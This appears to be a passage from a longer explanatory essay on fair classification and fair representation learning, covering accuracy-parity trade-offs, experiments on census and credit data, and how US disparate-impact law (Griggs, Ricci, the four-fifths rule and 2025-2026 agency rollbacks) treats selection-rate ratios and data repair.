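The merged cells do worse because the encoder that produced them ignores the group. Cell 1 is more common in group 0, and cell 3 is more common in group 1 by the same amount. To satisfy parity, any rule based only on the cell must therefore select both with the same probability, so it will be wrong about many people in one or the other. The difference between 0.7 and 0.3 comes from not using the group. The drawback of using it is that two equally qualified people from cell 3 can receive different records, depending on their group and on a lottery.

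Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, give a general recipe for an encoder that knows the group. It ranks the members of each group by their probability of a positive label, cuts both rankings at the same percentages, and releases only the slice each person falls in. Here the slices are:

| Slice | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
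| Top 20% | Qualified | Qualified |
| Next 30% | Unqualified | Qualified |
| Bottom 50% | Unqualified | Unqualified |

The summed error is 0.3 whether the employer selects the top slice or the top two. But if group 0 is a tenth of the applicants, selecting two slices causes 30 mistakes per 1,000 people and selecting one causes 270. Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the best classifier on such a representation is as accurate as the best classifier that satisfies parity on the original data. The proof assumes that the owner knows the true distribution, and the ranking is specific to one label.

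### Constraining one classifier

An employer who can be trusted to limit the gap doesn't need altered data. Menon and Williamson derive the most accurate classifier for a given emphasis on parity. It selects a person with data x if

Pr(Y = 1 | x) − ½ > λ·(Pr(S = 1 | x) − Pr(S = 1))

With λ = 0, this rule selects everyone who is more likely than not to have a positive label. A positive λ raises the threshold for people whose data suggest they are in group 1 and lowers it for people whose data suggest they are in group 0. If the classifier may use the group itself, the rule becomes a fixed threshold for each group. The employer can train two ordinary models, one to predict the label and one to predict the group, and then adjust λ without retraining either.

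The formula also shows which decisions can be reversed with little loss of accuracy. Reversing the most accurate decision for someone whose probability of a positive label is p adds |2p − 1| expected mistakes. For a borderline person with p = 0.55 this is 0.1, but in the three-cell example every label is certain, so every reversal adds one full mistake. A limit on the gap doesn't reduce accuracy if the most accurate classifier already satisfies it. For tighter limits, Menon and Williamson prove that the loss of accuracy is a convex function of the limit, so each further equal reduction in the gap loses at least as much accuracy as the one before.

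The table compares the lowest summed error for one constrained classifier with the lowest for any classifier after the owner has merged cells 1 and 3:

| Largest gap allowed | One classifier that knows the group | One classifier that sees only the cell | Any classifier on the merged cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

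Merging lowers accuracy for employers who could have used the group or who were allowed some gap, but it causes no further loss for an employer who sees only the cell and must satisfy parity exactly.

### The cost of mistrust

*Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019) calls this extra loss the cost of mistrust. It is the gap between the best balance of error and fairness that a buyer can reach from the representation and the best balance from the original data, with the same λ for both. McNamara's thesis, *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness* (2019), gives an exact formula. The cost is 0 if the best constrained classifier on the original data would make the same decision about everyone who shares a value of the representation. Merging cells 1 and 3 breaks this condition whenever that classifier would select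 one cell and reject the other.

For a single known label, the owner can avoid the extra loss of accuracy by releasing only the decisions of the best constrained classifier. The predictability bound for those decisions equals that classifier's parity gap, so protecting against every classifier loses no more accuracy than constraining one.

With two labels, some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Suppose the labels follow the same pattern as the retailer's and the phone company's features, so that each is positive for half of each group, but the two always agree in group 1 and always differ in group 0. If the original data reveal both labels, two buyers can each predict a different label perfectly with no parity gap. But a representation that lets both buyers do this also reveals the group. If the groups are equal in size and the bound on the parity gap must be 0, the two buyers' overall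 error rates add up to at least 0.5. Releasing only the first label achieves this minimum, but leaves the second buyer guessing at random. Zhao and Gordon's limit does not reveal this loss, because each label has the same base rate in both groups.

An owner who doesn't know the labels can't calculate the cost of mistrust but can bound it, as McNamara shows. If people with similar data have similar probabilities of a positive label and of belonging to group 1, the cost is at most a constant times the average distance the encoder moves a record. This bound gives a theoretical reason to include a reconstruction term, as LAFTR does.

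Whether the protection justifies the lost accuracy depends on the buyer. McNamara recommends hiding the attribute when the buyer gains financially from accurate but unfair decisions, or when the data become public and nobody can foresee their uses. In his example, a credit bureau cleans the data, a bank makes the decisions and a government authority oversees both. If the bank must instead report its decisions to a regulator that can enforce penalties, constraining its classifier may be the better option. McNamara and colleagues attribute the benefits of a cleaned representation to its restrictions on adversarial users, and its drawbacks to the same restrictions on everyone else.

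### Measurements on real data

Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network to predict income on the Adult data, with and without an adversary that guesses sex. The base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a difference of 0.197. The last column subtracts each classifier's gap from this difference:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Summed error | Parity gap | Least summed error possible at this gap |
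|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The network makes far more mistakes than the theorem's minimum, because these data don't determine income exactly. Even without an adversary, its summed error is 0.275, above the minimum of 0.197 for exact parity. The theorem therefore doesn't show that this network must lose any accuracy to reach parity.

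In practice, a weight of 5 removed most of the gap and raised the overall error by only 0.9 percentage points. Increasing the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points and barely changed the gap. Predicting a low income for everyone has an error of 24.6% and no gap. The network without an adversary has an error 8.9 points lower. A weight of 5 loses about a tenth of that improvement, and a weight of 50 loses half.

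Recent work also finds that constraining a single classifier can reduce its accuracy only slightly. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports a parity gap near zero on the Adult dataset, with accuracy about 1% lower than that of the best-performing baselines. The survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that building fairness into a classifier's training typically gives the best trade-off, while methods that alter the data often lack strong guarantees about how much accuracy is lost.

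However, direct comparisons don't always favour the constrained classifier. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) plots accuracy against parity on Adult for representation methods, including LAFTR, and for predictors trained with a fairness penalty. The paper's own representation method, FREM, consistently beat the baselines on Adult under equal opportunity, which requires equal selection rates among people with a positive label. The sensitive attribute is continuous, so these gaps are not directly comparable with those between two groups.

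The choice of accuracy measure can also change which method does best. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares a general-purpose tabular model trained for fairness with separate classifiers constrained for each task. On income data from Alabama with age as the sensitive attribute, the constrained classifiers had the better trade-off for equalized odds, while the general model was competitive on parity. With AUC as the performance measure, the general model did best overall for gender, race and age. The constraint method mixes several classifiers at random, which makes its scores less useful for ranking people.

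Most tests of representations also leave out the main source of the cost of mistrust. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) points out that many papers measure accuracy only on the task used to train the encoder. An encoder can score well on such a test by discarding everything irrelevant to that task, which is close to releasing one classifier's decisions. The score is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy buyers with other tasks would lose.

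### When the labels are wrong

All these figures measure accuracy against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose 30% of group 0 are qualified people in cell 1 whom prejudiced managers marked as unqualified. The true base rate is then 0.5 in both groups. The rule "select cell 3" has a measured error of 0, but it wrongly rejects 30% of group 0.

An employer could reach parity by also selecting three-fifths of group 0's members in cell 1 by lottery. This would raise the measured error in group 0 from 0 to 0.30 but lower the true error from 0.30 to 0.24. The lottery would correctly select 18% of the group, wrongly select 12% and leave another 12% wrongly rejected, and the last two make up the true error of 0.24.

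Critics of parity can reply that better evidence, such as a work sample, could identify the people the managers misjudged, which a lottery can't do. If the labels were right, the lottery selects 30% of group 0 even though none of those people can do the job. Reaching parity by selecting fewer people from group 1 would instead reject three-fifths of its qualified members.

Hardt and colleagues make this case with an outcome that doesn't depend on a manager's opinion. They used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and recorded whether each person later fell at least 90 days behind on any account. Their hypothetical lender makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of avoiding this:

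| Rule for setting score thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same threshold for every race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Parity | 69.8% |

With the same threshold for everyone, Black people who would have repaid found it much harder to get a loan than others who would have repaid. Under parity, they found it easier than the others did. The size of the profit losses depends on the chosen outcome. Hardt and colleagues counted trouble on any account, which is much more common than default on an individual new loan (about 2%), because the higher rate makes the differences between the criteria clearer.

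Defenders of parity can argue for it even when the labels are accurate. A group may have a worse record because of long-term disadvantage, and decisions based on that record can prolong the disadvantage. In McNamara's example, if disadvantage has raised one group's reoffence rate, a rule that equalises treatment only among people with the same outcome can justify imprisoning more of that group. On this view, we should accept some loss of accuracy to avoid adding to the disadvantage. Critics can still object that this loss falls on individual applicants, lenders or the public, regardless of who caused the disadvantage.

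### Equal error rates instead of equal selection rates

Those who trust the labels can choose equalized odds, a criterion that a perfect classifier satisfies. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) train the encoder against two adversaries, one for each true label, to make the groups' representations look alike among people with the same label. If the representations match completely, every classifier that uses them satisfies equalized odds, and its parity gap is at most the difference in base rates. The lower limit on summed error then falls to 0.

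In the three-cell example, the owner can do this by merging cells 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 3. All unqualified people then have one value and all qualified people have the other. The employer makes no mistakes, and the parity gap is 0.3.

Another option is accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups. Hiding the attribute doesn't reliably produce it. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the largest adversary weight reduced the statistical parity gap from 0.189 to 0.028, but the difference in error rates fell only from 0.115 to 0.112. They attribute this to noise in the data and to differences between the groups' best decision rules. Zhao and colleagues' method targets equal error rates more directly. It was more accurate than existing representation methods on a balanced dataset. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method to achieve accuracy parity, but it lost accuracy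 overall.

Any bias in the labels also biases both criteria. When the prejudiced managers' ratings are used as labels, "select cell 3" appears to satisfy equalized odds and accuracy parity perfectly, but it rejects 60% of the qualified people in group 0 and none of those in group 1.

Statistics alone can't show whether the labels and scores are trustworthy. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with the same joint distribution of race, repayment and score. In one, the most accurate credit score uses a proxy for race, such as the language spoken at home, that doesn't itself influence repayment. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which directly determines the chance of repayment but differs between races. No test based only on race, repayment and score can therefore distinguish profiling by race from an assessment of wealth. The owner needs to know how the labels and features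 were produced to decide whether a loss of accuracy is a real loss.

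## How US disparate-impact law treats the ratio and the repair

Under US employment law, unequal selection rates alone don't show whether an employer has discriminated. The four-fifths ratio that Feldman and colleagues formalised can help start a lawsuit, but it doesn't decide the outcome. The law also forbids employers to treat people differently by group, and many methods for equalising selection rates involve such treatment.

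### Griggs and the order of proof

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call intentional discrimination disparate treatment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court extended Title VII to neutral-looking practices with unequal effects. The company's diploma and test requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that a lack of intent did not excuse procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" against a group.

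In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which usually means showing with data that it measures or predicts job performance.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the three steps of a case under the statute:

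1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The selection-rate ratio is evidence only for step 1 of a disparate-impact case. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that an employer can justify a disparate impact, so their theorem covers only that step.

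The predictability test shows that *some* classifier could produce a disparity from the data. That isn't enough to complete step 1, because a plaintiff must point to a practice that the employer actually uses. In the three-cell example, an employer who selects cell 2 has no gap, so a plaintiff has no disparity to challenge.

### What the ratio leaves out

Courts have never adopted the four-fifths rule as the legal test for disparate impact. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact. The agencies that issued the rule called it a "rule of thumb" for deciding which employers to investigate.

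The selection ratio used in the four-fifths rule doesn't account for sample size. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. The first firm has 100 applicants of each sex, and the second has 10 of each. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its ratio would have indicated an adverse impact on men under the rule.

Courts therefore often ask whether chance could explain the difference. If men and women had equal prospects at both firms, a difference at least this large would arise about 10% of the time at the first firm and 60% of the time at the second, according to a chi-squared test. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although both firms fail the four-fifths rule.

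With large samples, a ratio above 0.8 can still come with a statistically significant difference. An employer who selects people by the feature that 50% of group 0 and 55% of group 1 have gets a ratio of 0.91. With 1,000 applicants from each group, a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in forty. Under the EEOC's text of the guidelines, differences too small to bring the ratio below 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms. So even when Feldman and colleagues' certificate at the 0.8 threshold is correct, it does not rule out a lawsuit.

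At very low selection rates, the ratio can look alarming even when the gap is not statistically significant. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the strictest cut-off gave a ratio of 0.72. The gap was only 0.0005, so an employer would typically need nearly 50,000 applicants from each group for the gap to be significant at the 5% level.

The ratio also depends on who applies. If an employer recruits widely among women and many of the new applicants are unqualified, the women's selection rate falls even if the employer hires more women than before. Under the guidelines, such a difference may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made the applicant pool atypical. Conversely, an employer who discourages women from applying can have a high ratio among those who still do. The guidelines let agencies take that into account too, but a predictability test on the applicants'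 data can't detect people who never applied.

### When a disparity is lawful

The rule "select cell 3" fails the four-fifths rule, but it selects every qualified applicant and nobody else, so the employer has a strong defence at step 2 if the qualification matters for the job. A data set can therefore fail the predictability test because it contains the very information that an employer may lawfully use.

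This defence is only as reliable as the evidence of who is qualified. A validation study based on prejudiced managers' ratings will make the rule look better than it is.

At step 3, the plaintiff needs an alternative rule with a smaller gap. Here the employer's rule makes no mistakes, and Zhao and Gordon's limit implies that any rule with a smaller gap makes some, so no alternative can match the employer's accuracy.

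Real classifiers make mistakes, which leaves more room for argument. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on census data, removing most of the parity gap added only 0.9 percentage points of error. A plaintiff could call the classifier with the smaller gap a less discriminatory alternative, and the employer could reply that the extra error makes it less effective.

A plaintiff looking for such an alternative may have neither the computing power to train a comparable model nor access to the employer's data. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the best possible trade-off between accuracy and parity instead. The plaintiff trains as few as seven small models, fits a curve to their results and extrapolates it to the size of the disputed model. If the disputed model lies far from the curve, a better one probably exists.

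The method requires a small sample of the training data and estimates of the model's size and how much data the employer used to train it. Cen and colleagues tested it on synthetic data, so its accuracy for a real hiring model is uncertain. A court might also want to see an actual alternative rather than evidence that one exists.

### Repair as different treatment

The repair that Feldman and colleagues propose can give a man and a woman with the same test score different repaired scores. An employer who selects applicants by their repaired scores equalises selection rates by treating these two applicants differently because of sex.

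The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which agencies reported each applicant's percentile within their own racial group. The repair also starts by ranking people within their group. It is less clear whether the ban covers repaired columns that aren't test results, such as years of experience, but the general prohibition on disparate treatment still applies to them.

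*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows why a bad ratio doesn't excuse different treatment. New Haven's fire department held promotion exams, and the city discarded the results because white candidates had done much better than others. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates, which is a ratio of 0.59. (Feldman and colleagues used data from these exams as one of their three test cases.)

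The Supreme Court accepted that the disparity was large enough for step 1 but held that the city had broken Title VII by discarding the results because of race. To do so lawfully, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The city had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative. An employer who repairs data only because the ratio is below 0.8, or because the data fail a predictability test, would be in a similar position.

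Defenders of repair can cite earlier cases such as *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Supreme Court allowed some voluntary, race-conscious plans by private employers. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges the ruling but suggests that later decisions may have weakened it. Even if *Weber* is still good law, it predates the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores, so it is weak support for repairing them.

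Measuring a disparity is legally much safer than repairing one. The guidelines require employers to keep records showing how their procedures affect each sex and the main racial and ethnic groups. An auditor can use such records to train an attribute predictor without changing anyone's score.

### Using the group only in training

Some methods try to avoid different treatment by using group membership only during training. The finished classifier never receives it, so two applicants who differ only in group get the same decision. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls these methods disparate learning processes and argues that many of them merely hide the different treatment.

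The argument is clearest when the other features X determine the group S, so that S = k(X) for some function k. Any rule f(X, S) then makes the same decisions as f(X, k(X)), which does not take S as an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that the second rule should be no less legally suspect than the first.

X usually reveals the group only in part. The classifier then favours people who resemble members of the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it. In a simulated hiring example, women had less work experience and longer hair than men on average, and past hiring had depended only on experience. A classifier trained to equalise hiring rates came close to doing so by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

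The effect also appeared in about 9,000 real applications to a computer science master's programme. To imitate past bias, Lipton and colleagues changed a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. Gender was hard to predict from the other features, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the group-blind method turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose other features resembled men's.

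Lipton and colleagues prove that the most accurate way to limit the gap or the ratio is to set a separate threshold for each group, which also keeps the order of applicants within each group. They compared this approach with a group-blind method on five public data sets. The thresholds in the last column were chosen to match the group-blind method's accuracy:

| Data set | Ratio without a constraint | Ratio with the group-blind method | Ratio with separate thresholds |
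|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Marketing | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee attrition | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer attrition | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

These results come from one group-blind method, which only approximates the constraint, so another such method might do better. But by the theorem, no group-blind method can be more accurate than the best separate thresholds at the same selection rates.

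The criticism also applies to encoders that learn from S but don't receive it later. Merging cells 1 and 3 treats everyone in them alike, whatever their group, but it removes the advantage that qualified people in cell 3 had over unqualified people in cell 1, including within the disadvantaged group.

Separate thresholds for different groups may be the most accurate option, but the 1991 Act forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests. Lipton and colleagues set "legal considerations aside" when they list the advantages of such thresholds, which an employer can't do. They also note that group-blind training fits well with *Ricci*. New Haven discarded test results after learning who had passed, whereas a developer can design a fairer classifier before anyone applies, so no applicant loses a result already earned.

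The owner can also leave out irrelevant features such as hair length, but this works less well for features that matter for the decision and differ between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses a group-blind method that favours applicants in subfields historically chosen by more women, such as human–computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. A woman who wants to study machine learning would be worse off for choosing a field with few women, so the method could reinforce the imbalance it was meant to correct.

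The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view than *Ricci* requires. It argues that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. By this reasoning, an employer who merged cells 1 and 3 to equalise selection rates between races would be discriminating, even though the encoder never receives anyone's race, but an employer who merged them to save storage space would not be. If courts accept this view, keeping S out of the encoder's inputs will not be enough to make removal lawful.

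### Federal agencies withdraw

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies not to enforce them. The order's stated objection, as quoted by the Justice Department, was to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups.

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that liability for unequal results pushes employers into decisions based on race. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and it reads each step of a case in the employer's favour:

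- The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job related by default.
- The plaintiff's alternative must work just as well, and a reasonable dispute about its cost or effectiveness favours the employer.

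Under this reading, the census classifier with 0.9 points more error would probably not qualify as an alternative, and the kind of extrapolated curve that Cen and colleagues propose might not either.

Other agencies have changed their rules. The Transportation Department announced in June that its civil rights regulations prohibit only intentional discrimination, as Claims Journal reported in *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed on 23 July with a rule that took effect immediately, without public comment. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), 60 civil rights and education groups condemned the change and pointed out that courts had recognised the standard for decades. The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned disparate-impact cases, arguing that they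 exceed its authority and effectively force companies to consider race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

On 30 June the EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). It has also sent a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the EEOC rescinds the Uniform Guidelines, the four-fifths rule will no longer be part of its regulations.

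### What agencies cannot repeal

None of this changes Title VII, which sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case and which only Congress can amend. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, notes that private plaintiffs can still sue after the June opinion, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that claims under state law also survive. A court may find the opinion persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

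The withdrawals matter more for schools and transport because Title VI of the same Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money, has no disparate-impact clause. The agencies had set that standard in their own regulations, so removing it there ends its federal enforcement.

Employers therefore face conflicting pressures. They may miss a disparity that leads to a private lawsuit if they stop checking selection rates, but if they check and then adjust their procedures, someone who loses out may sue for disparate treatment. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes the opinion as complicating decisions about whether to keep testing.

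Local rules can still require the calculation. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's 2023 rules for these audits use an "impact ratio", which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Employers must publish the results, but the rules set no minimum ratio, so a ratio below 0.8 doesn't by itself break the city's law.

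A case now before the Supreme Court could affect methods that equalise results without using group membership. On 19 October 2026 the Court agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) explains that pupils qualify for a lottery by their test results, and those at more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores. Parents of Asian American pupils say the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino pupils, while the district calls it a "colorblind lottery".

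The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American pupils were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether a group claiming that a race-neutral policy targeted it must show disproportionate harm. If such harm is not required, a public body that uses a group-blind encoder could face a claim of intentional discrimination even when selection rates are equal. The case concerns public schools under the Constitution, not private employers under Title VII, but the same question about purpose arises whenever someone chooses an encoder for its effect on racial balance.
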